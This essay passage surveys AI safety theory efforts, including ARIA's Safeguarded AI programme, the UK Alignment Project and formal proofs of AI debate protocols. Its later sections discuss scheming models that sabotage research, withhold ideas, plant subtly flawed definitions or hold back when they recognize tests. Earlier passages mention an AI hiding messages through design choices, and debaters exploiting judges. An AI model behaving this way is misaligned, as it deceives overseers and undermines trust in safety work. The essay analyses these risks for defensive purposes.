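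Dalrymple replied that scientific theories are much simpler than the machines people build with them. A chip has billions of parts, but the physics behind it can be stated fairly briefly and has held up well at the scales that matter for infrastructure. An AI's design and its proof that the design is safe might be too complicated for people to follow, but the proof would rest on assumptions they could just about understand. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those assumptions with help from AI. The model would only need to support proofs of claims such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not predict the weather 15 years ahead.

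Dalrymple's answer on specifications is to limit what people ask for. Someone might ask an AI locked in a secure container to design a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and the AI might hide a message in its choice among them. So the specification would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, to leave only one best design, which the AI could prove was best. Dalrymple guesses that tasks with unique answers like this account for 5 to 12% of GDP.

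This is a fairly good answer for power grids and factories. But it leaves out most of what people want AI to do, including writing, advising and negotiating, where the harm depends on what people believe and how they react, which no short theory predicts. Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple and later succeeded him at ARIA, accepts that even for software, getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system is "genuinely hard" (Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*).

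The proposal also depended on governments making everyone with enough computing power use AI in this way or an equally safe one. Dalrymple no longer thinks that is feasible. He now expects many AI systems to be aligned, and wants to give them tools for proving things to one another.

### ARIA: a large programme that kept changing

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was already funding Dalrymple's version of the idea. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. ARIA divided the work into scaffolding (theory and software), machine learning, and applications. Two funding notices, Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025),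 describe some of the original plans.

| Part | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10 to 16 awards, up to £3.5 million in the first year | 22 projects, 7 of them closed |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million for 3 to 6 teams | Continuing, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to theory and software |
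| Applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, in two phases | ARIA dropped the second phase and chose eight cybersecurity projects instead |

The theorists had an unusually concrete goal, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as a single dissertation-length document defining the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The 22 projects approached this through fields including probability, logic and several branches of category theory, which studies how mathematical structures fit together. One of the closed projects was Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic approach to AI safety, probably the nearest to MIRI's old agenda.

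John Baez, a mathematician whose work influenced the programme but who chose not to join it, described what happened next in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was to combine all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Then the programme separated all but a few teams from the main project and let them do what they wanted. The few that remained would work on a software core, Myers's own theory of how systems combine, and some example applications. This is an outsider's account, and Baez warned that it might contain errors, but it fits the trouble that separately written definitions caused in Flyspeck and the textbook projects. Settling on a core first and then recruiting specialists to extend it would probably have taken less work.

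*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) sets out that core theory. It covers several kinds of system, including Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places. For example, a "load" step might take one token from "empty truck" and one from "pallet waiting" and put one in "loaded truck". If a factory's own net puts tokens in "pallet waiting", people can join the two nets at that place. The theory describes such joins for many kinds of system, so that software can build large models from small ones. Ink & Switch hosts a notebook about the programme that extends Petri nets with random events and continuously changing quantities, and applies them to a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor plant.

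So far the reuse seems to be mostly internal. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026) recasts the theory in a more general form, but Myers is an author of both papers. The programme itself has drawn heavily on existing mathematics. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) says that his work on combining systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, helped inspire Myers's theory. Matteo Capucci, one of the funded researchers, replied under the post that much of the category theorists' job was combining existing methods, and that the new part was "mostly in doing all of it at once".

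ARIA ended the machine-learning plan abruptly. It had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he mentioned to colleagues that they would probably select nobody, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the needed abilities. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Stopping wasted some people's time, but it avoided spending almost a third of the budget on abilities that the AI companies were about to supply. Any organization that plans several years of AI-assisted theory should expect to make decisions like this.

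The programme then became more practical. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Under a 2026 call, ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds and verifies security-critical software (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026)). One such team could receive as much as ARIA had set aside for all its theorists in their first year. The eight chosen projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones, according to ARIA. Under the current version of the call, teams work in eight-week cycles, after which a central "red team" attacks each verified system (ARIA).

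An attack is a good acceptance test because it can expose a wrong assumption, which a proof checker can't do. Its model is HACMS, an American defense program in which verified components such as seL4 withstood attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. But the test measures software security, so it would not show whether the general theory of world models is useful for anything else.

That theory has taken longer. In July 2026 Dalrymple expected the main document, hundreds of pages long, to appear in September. He said that people had nothing to try out yet, but that useful tools were on track for the end of 2027. He also said that, as a strategy for preventing dangerous superintelligence, the work would have needed to be ready already.

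ARIA's plans for storing proofs resemble Prove2Me in some ways. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a database in which agents work on their own copies. The system checks each proof as it is stored, and doesn't have to recheck everything else when new facts are added. When two agents' changes conflict, the database should report which mathematical constraint they violate, not just which lines of text differ. Kolm, an early version, is under development and should be able to import results that Lean has checked. Ammann lists the upkeep of these tools after 2027 as an open question.

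### The Alignment Project: sixty grants

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers also worked on the debate theorem, spread its money much more widely. Its Alignment Project began in 2025 as a £15 million fund (UK government's *The Alignment Project*). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and government bodies in Canada and Australia.

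Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get cloud computing, and UK AISI offers them an alignment expert to help shape the project and discuss ideas. The expert's help could be the most valuable part for theorists, since the fund wants to attract people from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science who may never have worked on AI safety. The advisory board includes Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer (DIGIT).

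The first projects have been running for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the fund by the theorems it has funded. Its stated aim is AI that is beneficial, reliable and under human control. That aim is too broad to check a theorem against, so each project needs a narrower test. Sixty separate grants protect the field against the kind of decision that ended MIRI's team. But if two projects define "honest" differently, neither team has much reason to find out.

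| | MIRI | ARC | ARIA | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does which part | One team chose the questions and answered them | One group sets the agenda, and outsiders can enter contests or work on its conjectures | A director commissions parts and can stop them | Grant holders run their own projects, with advice |
| Record of what depends on what | Papers and posts | Papers and posts | One long document, and later a proof database | Presumably each project's own papers |
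| Who maintains the results | Former staff, if they find funding | ARC | Undecided after 2027 | Presumably the grant holders |
| What counts as done | A concept becomes clearer | A proof, a refutation, or an estimate as good as sampling | Verified software survives an attack | Probably varies by project |

Safety theory lags furthest behind formal mathematics in the second and third rows. If ARC changed a definition, nobody could list the results it affected, whereas Lean can do this for Mathlib. Experts can remember these dependencies across a few dozen papers, but they couldn't if agents began writing thousands of lemmas.

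### What AI systems have contributed so far

As of late 2026, there are few clear public cases of AI systems proving, refuting or formalizing results in safety theory. Unpublished work may well exist, especially inside AI companies, but the best-documented examples come from related fields.

One is the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) describes Lean proofs that two standard learning algorithms settle on the right answers with probability 1. The proofs rely on a theorem about quantities whose average may rise only by amounts with a finite total, a looser version of the condition on the robot's score. Gemini and ChatGPT served as tutors in Lean and were good at proving statements that a person had already formalized. According to the paper, however, humans dominated the collaboration, and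 language models could not yet reliably translate statements into Lean or design a framework that others could extend.

Part of that judgment is now out of date, because agents formalized whole textbooks in 2026, though they still wrote some bad definitions. The theorems have limited relevance to safety because they show that an idealized algorithm learns the value of actions under a given reward, without addressing whether that reward is a good one.

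*Lean4Agent* (2026) is closer to safety because it uses Lean to model the workflows of AI agents and check what they do. It contrasts this with earlier uses of Lean, which mostly concerned subjects with precise specifications. An agent calls an opaque language model and passes information between steps in ways no one has written down, and its result depends on the whole sequence of steps. A proof can cover how the steps fit together, but the model's behavior within a step would presumably still have to be assumed or tested.

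AI has done much more for the software around AI systems. The agents that verified the xv6 kernel proved the kind of property one would want in a container for an untrusted AI. Several of ARIA's new projects depend on agents being able to prove such properties routinely.

The shortage of AI-written safety theory probably has more to do with a lack of suitable problems than with the models' ability to prove things. Few open questions in the field have an exact statement, and some of those that do are out of reach. For example, refuting ARC's no-coincidence conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem. If P equaled NP, a fast program could decide directly whether a circuit had the strange property, and the conjecture would be true. ARC's estimation contest is a more practical target for agents, because a program can score every attempt and a small improvement still counts.

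## 2025 to 2026: which arrangements would carry over to safety theory

Two theorems about AI debate are among the few results in safety theory that already have exact statements and full proofs. One, from 2023, has a Lean formalization. The other is the prover-estimator theorem, whose first version used a faulty definition. Planning a formalization project for them gives a rough idea of how much effort the methods of the large mathematics projects would take in safety theory, and how much of the work they would leave undone.

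### The 2023 theorem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The paper considers long tasks in which some steps call for judgment, such as reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The reviewer has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and the oracle answers whether a study has such a flaw.

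A person could check the whole review by reading every step. In the debate, one AI does the review and writes down each step. Where a step needs judgment, it states a probability, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study flawed. A second AI can stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong. Human raters then repeatedly answer only the question at that step. In this example, the first AI wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%.

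Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task, so the theorem requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that shifting the oracle's chance of a "yes" by at most δ on every question shifts the chance of a final "yes" by at most Kδ. For such procedures, the honest AI wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human judgments grows with K² but does not depend on the length of the task.

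That number is still enormous. The protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 judgments to settle a dispute, which is about 20 million when K is 1. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof easy, and anyone who wants to use the theorem would need much smaller ones.

### How the newer protocol makes lying expensive

The 2023 protocol requires the first AI to write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check in full. In prover-estimator debate, the AIs split a claim into parts and follow only one of them, which takes much less work but can let a dishonest AI make a false claim without being caught. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when the number is really the product of two enormous primes. It splits this into smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. Both AIs can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know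 some part must be false, but nobody knows a fast way to find out which. The estimator can give every part the same small chance of being false, and the prover can't point to one where that estimate is badly wrong.

The honest prover's guarantee depends on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now call a split of a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors tend to coincide. Suppose a true claim has four true subclaims, any three of which are enough to establish it. The conclusion fails only if at least two answers are wrong. The average number of wrong answers is at most 4ε, so this happens with probability at most 4ε/2 = 2ε, and ρ is 2. If the claim needed all four subclaims, one wrong answer would be enough to make the conclusion fail, and ρ would be 4.

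With one level of splitting and ρ = 2, the prover earns points in three stages:

1. The estimator gives the main claim a probability. If the prover says the claim is true, it earns 1/4 of that probability on average.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the main claim. The prover earns half the change if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses half if it didn't.
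3. The prover picks a subclaim, and a person judges it. The prover earns the full gap between the truth and the estimator's probability, again if it named the right direction.

An honest estimator gives everything 100%, and the prover earns 0.25. If the estimator instead gives the main claim only 40%, the prover earns 0.1 in the first stage. If the estimator then tells the truth about the subclaims, the implied probability rises from 40% to 100%, and the prover earns another 0.3. To stay consistent with 40%, the estimator would have to give the two subclaims chances of being false that add up to 60%. Split evenly, that gives each subclaim a 70% chance of being true, and the prover earns 0.3 when the judge finds that one of them is true. Either way the prover ends up with 0.4, so the estimator loses 0.15 by lying.

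If the claim needed all four subclaims and the weights stayed the same, the estimator could stay consistent by giving each subclaim 85%. The prover would then earn 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, and the lie would carry no penalty, which is why the theorem needs stability.

With d levels of splitting, an honest prover receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A suitable estimator can limit any prover's reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin, so the prover does best by answering correctly.

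The proof that such an estimator exists uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every answer. Each step finds a test the prover could use to distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, then adjusts the probabilities, until no such test remains. Nobody could run this procedure, because every step uses the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size is also large. With four subclaims per split, three levels, ρ = 2 and a guarantee of at least 90% correct answers, it is about 90 billion steps for each bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. A trained model might learn good estimates with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

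### The theorem as a project

A team would not have to start from nothing. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains Lean code for the 2023 theorem, covering its correctness and the number of questions each participant asks. Geoffrey Irving, a coauthor of both theorems, wrote it mainly to learn Lean. But Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, also mentioned that the basic setting was now in place for follow-up results. A plan for the prover-estimator theorem might look like this:

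| Item | Content | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle computation | A procedure that can ask for human judgments | In the 2023 code, but may need adapting |
| Decomposition | How a claim splits into subclaims, level by level | Oracle computation |
| Answerability | The prover can answer every subclaim correctly | Decomposition |
| Stability | The condition with ρ | Decomposition |
| Protocol | The order of moves and the payoffs | Decomposition |
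| Descent bound | A textbook limit on how many adjustments the estimator needs | |
| Indistinguishability lemma | Some estimator gives probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth | Descent bound |
| Estimator lemma | An honest estimator limits what a dishonest prover earns | Protocol, indistinguishability lemma |
| Prover lemma | An honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ | Protocol, answerability, stability |
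| Main theorem | Both guarantees | Estimator lemma, prover lemma |
| Training theorem | If training reaches an equilibrium, the prover is usually right | Main theorem, a definition of equilibrium |

Only the prover lemma uses the definition of stability directly. If someone improves that definition, agents have to redo the prover lemma and recheck the two theorems, but they don't have to change the estimator's side.

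To use Lean, the team would also have to fix small errors. In the July 2026 version, the formula for the prover's final payoff adds up the rounds but omits the initial reward, which the proof counts. Under the formula as written, an honest prover facing an honest estimator would earn nothing, and the prover lemma would be false. The fix is obvious to a human reader, but someone has to make it in the formal statement before agents start proving things about it.

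Buzzard's four questions would be the first part of the acceptance test. Safety theory needs more than that, because its definitions are new. Three further checks seem worthwhile:

- **Known cases.** Before anyone proves the theorem, specialists agree on examples that each definition has to get right. The split that needs any three of four true subclaims should have ρ = 2, and the one that needs all four should have ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that stability matches "fractional block sensitivity", an existing measure of how easily a yes-or-no function changes its answer. A formal proof of that match would tie the new definition to one that other people have studied.
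- **An example that meets every assumption.** Otherwise the theorem could be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions.
- **A second use.** Someone outside the team should be able to prove a related theorem with the same definitions. A natural candidate is *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies computations that consult an oracle but replaces the two debaters with a single prover.

### What only experiments can test

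A separate list should record what has to be true of real models and people before the theorem says anything about them:

- **The judge gets the last question right.** The theorem treats human judgment as the truth. In experiments with AI judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat their baselines when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that picking the best of ten attempts raised accuracy by 20 to 40%, but was also enough in some cases for debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.
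- **Training finds the right strategies.** The training theorem assumes that the estimator always responds almost as well as possible to the prover. When Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained debaters, the agents instead settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or made the debate uninformative.
- **The prover knows the answers to its own subclaims.** A model might be right about a large claim and still be unable to answer the smaller questions that would justify it.
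- **Useful arguments are stable.** *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that the 2025 version obtained stability from a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, and that the protocol could not check their independence. The corrected definition allows errors to coincide, but someone still has to measure how often models' arguments meet it.

Guan and Hou's result doesn't contradict the theorem, since the theorem describes an equilibrium and their training didn't reach a useful one. But it suggests that an organization should run small experiments before it produces a polished proof.

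Even if every item on the list held, debate would be only part of an argument that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the rest. According to its summary, debate also needs good human input and a guarantee that the model explores enough possible behavior during training. The argument covers low-stakes settings, where training can continue while people use the system.

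### What the proof would cost

The estimate below applies the rates Gloeckle and colleagues paid for their combinatorics textbook to the August Fermat run. Output tokens accounted for 14% of the cost of the textbook work, and reading accounted for the rest.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of output | $14,000 ÷ 561 million tokens | $25 per million |
| Output of the Fermat run | 6,000 million tokens × $25 per million | $150,000 |
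| Output and reading | $150,000 ÷ 0.14 | About $1.07 million |
| Average per theorem | $1.07 million ÷ 30,300 | About $35 |
| Debate project | 200 theorems × $35 | About $7,000 |

The figure of 200 theorems is a guess that allows for each item in the plan to break into many smaller ones. The textbook project cost about $290 for each of its 340 targets, which gives a similar estimate of about $6,000 for 20 targets. Current prices may differ, and agents might get stuck unexpectedly, but even a tenfold overrun would cost only $70,000.

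People would still have to read the definitions and the final theorems. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements to be faithful. Suppose two specialists in complexity theory and Lean each spent two weeks on this review, and a machine-learning researcher spent a week on the list of assumptions. At $5,000 per person per week, the review would cost $25,000, more than three times the cost of the proof. These are guesses too, but the review would probably still cost more than the proof unless the agents did very badly. The experiments could easily cost more than both.

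It is also much easier to buy more proofs than more review. An organization can start a hundred more agents in an afternoon, but only a few dozen people may be able to tell whether a definition of stability suits the arguments that AI systems make.

### Five ways to organize the work

An in-house team that directs agents seems best for settling the definitions and fitting the parts together. Axiom's staff did this kind of work every day during the classification, and the theorists at ARIA had trouble when separate teams had to combine their formalisms. The danger is that one organization's judgment decides everything. MIRI's agent foundations team lost its place when its managers' priorities changed. A team can also share a blind spot, as evidently happened with the first prover-estimator preprint.

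The history of that preprint is one case that slightly favors grants. The three people who found and fixed the error joined the paper later, from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin. A grant to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson supported one of them, and a US government-funded AI institute supported another. This fits the idea that grants are good for bringing in specialists who can attack a definition or try a different one. The likely failure is that each recipient writes separate definitions and nobody compares them. A funder could reduce this risk by paying recipients to prove how their definitions relate to existing ones.

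Once the definitions are stable, an open platform such as Prove2Me could produce the proofs cheaply. Anthropic reports that a small experiment with three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. That theorem says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, and the debate theorem may well be easier to formalize. But published statements on Prove2Me can't change, so a new definition of stability would require new copies of everything that depends on it. Captains can edit their statements before publication, and a safety project should probably stay at that stage much longer than a project about settled mathematics. It is also unclear whether volunteers would use their tokens on safety lemmas when they could help prove a famous theorem.

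A maintained library is the best place for definitions that several results share. For example, the 2023 debate theorem, the prover-estimator theorem and the single-prover work all concern computations that consult an oracle. Irving wrote his own version of finite probability distributions for the 2023 code and suggested that it might belong in Mathlib. The training theorem would need some game theory, which *lunatic at large's shortform* reported as almost completely absent from Mathlib. Good review is slow, as Mathlib shows. A safety library would also have few users, so bad definitions could go unnoticed for years. It should probably start small, with two or three paid maintainers.

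How well a prize works depends on how easily someone can judge the entries. In 1908, a prize of 100,000 gold marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic. AI could now produce that many in an hour. This would be harmless if the theorem were already stated in Lean, because comparator would reject the wrong proofs automatically. ARC's 2022 prizes had no such check, so its researchers had to judge the entries. In the debate project, a good prize might reward anyone who reduces the number of human judgments from 20 million without adding assumptions. Polymath's work on prime gaps shows how well people can coordinate around lowering a number. But a lower number can't show whether the theorem is the right one to prove.

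The debate project would probably need most of these arrangements at different times. The in-house team would write the first definitions, grant holders would try to break them, and agents or an open platform would prove the lemmas. Maintainers would maintain the results that others depend on. Running all five from the start would be a mistake, because it would quickly produce many proofs that depend on definitions the specialists were about to replace.

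### Can AI automate the search for concepts?

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much if nobody knows what to prove. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics, because people have a good record of judging such work. He worries more about "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include attempts to define agency, the theory behind logical induction and the original proposal for debate.

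He proposes automating experimental safety research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. If so, they could build it first and then get its help with the conceptual work.

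Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI-run research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI intends to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Later results expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in safety research the first sign of one could be a dangerous system that has already been released.

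They also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose three arguments for a system's safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If all three fail whenever one shared assumption is false, it could be 1 in 10. Two of them, Irving and Buhl, have worked on debate, and they say it may not be enough because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

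In a LessWrong reply to Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader thinks the imbalance between capabilities and safety research may be permanent. The reader argues that developers can eventually judge capabilities research by revenue and try again when it fails, while safety research depends on human judgment and may not get a second chance.

The critics are probably right that concepts limit progress more than proofs do, as the faulty definition in the debate preprint suggests. But cheap proofs can make concepts easier to test. At $7,000 per attempt, a team could try ten definitions of stability for $70,000 and find out which support the theorem and which allow counterexamples. The results would give conceptual work some of the feedback Carlsmith is looking for, although they can't show which definition fits real arguments.

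A dependency graph could also help identify correlated evidence if it included empirical assumptions as well as lemmas. For example, readers could see that three safety arguments share a weak point because they all assume "the judge gets the last question right." The graph would not reveal errors that agents have in common because of their shared training.

### When the number of theorems becomes the goal

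An organization that spends millions of dollars on safety theory will want to measure the results, and theorems are easy to count. But agents could prove that thousands of voting rules are stable, with a different ρ for each, without making any AI system safer. *Takes on automating alignment* argues that models do well on long tasks when they have a metric to improve, so it is important to find tasks where a better score leads to safer systems.

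A project could use better measures, such as how many of its assumptions have experimental support, how often outsiders use its definitions, or how many human judgments a protocol needs. People and agents could game these too. For instance, someone might reduce the number of judgments by assuming that human raters almost always agree. Fixing the theorem's assumptions in a challenge file would prevent that, but it would not stop people from choosing an easy theorem.

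The best protection is probably to have someone explain, before the agents start, what people would do differently if the theorem were true. There is a decent answer for the prover-estimator theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, all of which researchers can try without waiting for a formal proof. If nobody can give such an answer for a proposed theorem, it shouldn't get a thousand agents, though it may still deserve a small grant.

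### Theory written by the systems it is about

People want safety theory partly because they don't fully trust AI systems, but AI would write most of it. Carlsmith considers models that are "scheming", or secretly working toward their own goals. Such a model could sabotage its research or withhold good ideas.

Formal proof deals well with one part of this problem, because a scheming model could not get a false lemma accepted unless it found a bug in every checker. *Automation collapse* suggests looking for research set-ups in which people define more of the structure, because the safety of these set-ups is easier to analyze. A good example is an agent that can only submit proofs of statements written by people.

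The risk is much greater if agents also write the definitions. A model could propose a notion of stability that admits a few misleading kinds of argument, and every proof about it would pass. Prove2Me's read-back step helps somewhat, because a separate agent explains the Lean statement without seeing the source. Using a model from another company would make collusion less likely, but models trained on similar data could still make the same mistake without colluding, which is one of Bowkis and colleagues' main concerns. People therefore need to approve the definitions, using test cases they chose before seeing the proposals.

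Checkers also can't detect a theorem that a model chose not to prove. An organization could give agents problems whose solutions it has kept secret and see whether they do as well as expected. A capable schemer might recognize these tests, so good results would be only weak evidence that agents aren't holding back. Holding back matters less for the debate project, where people already have a proof and would easily notice a missing lemma, than for open-ended research, where nobody knows what the agents should have found.
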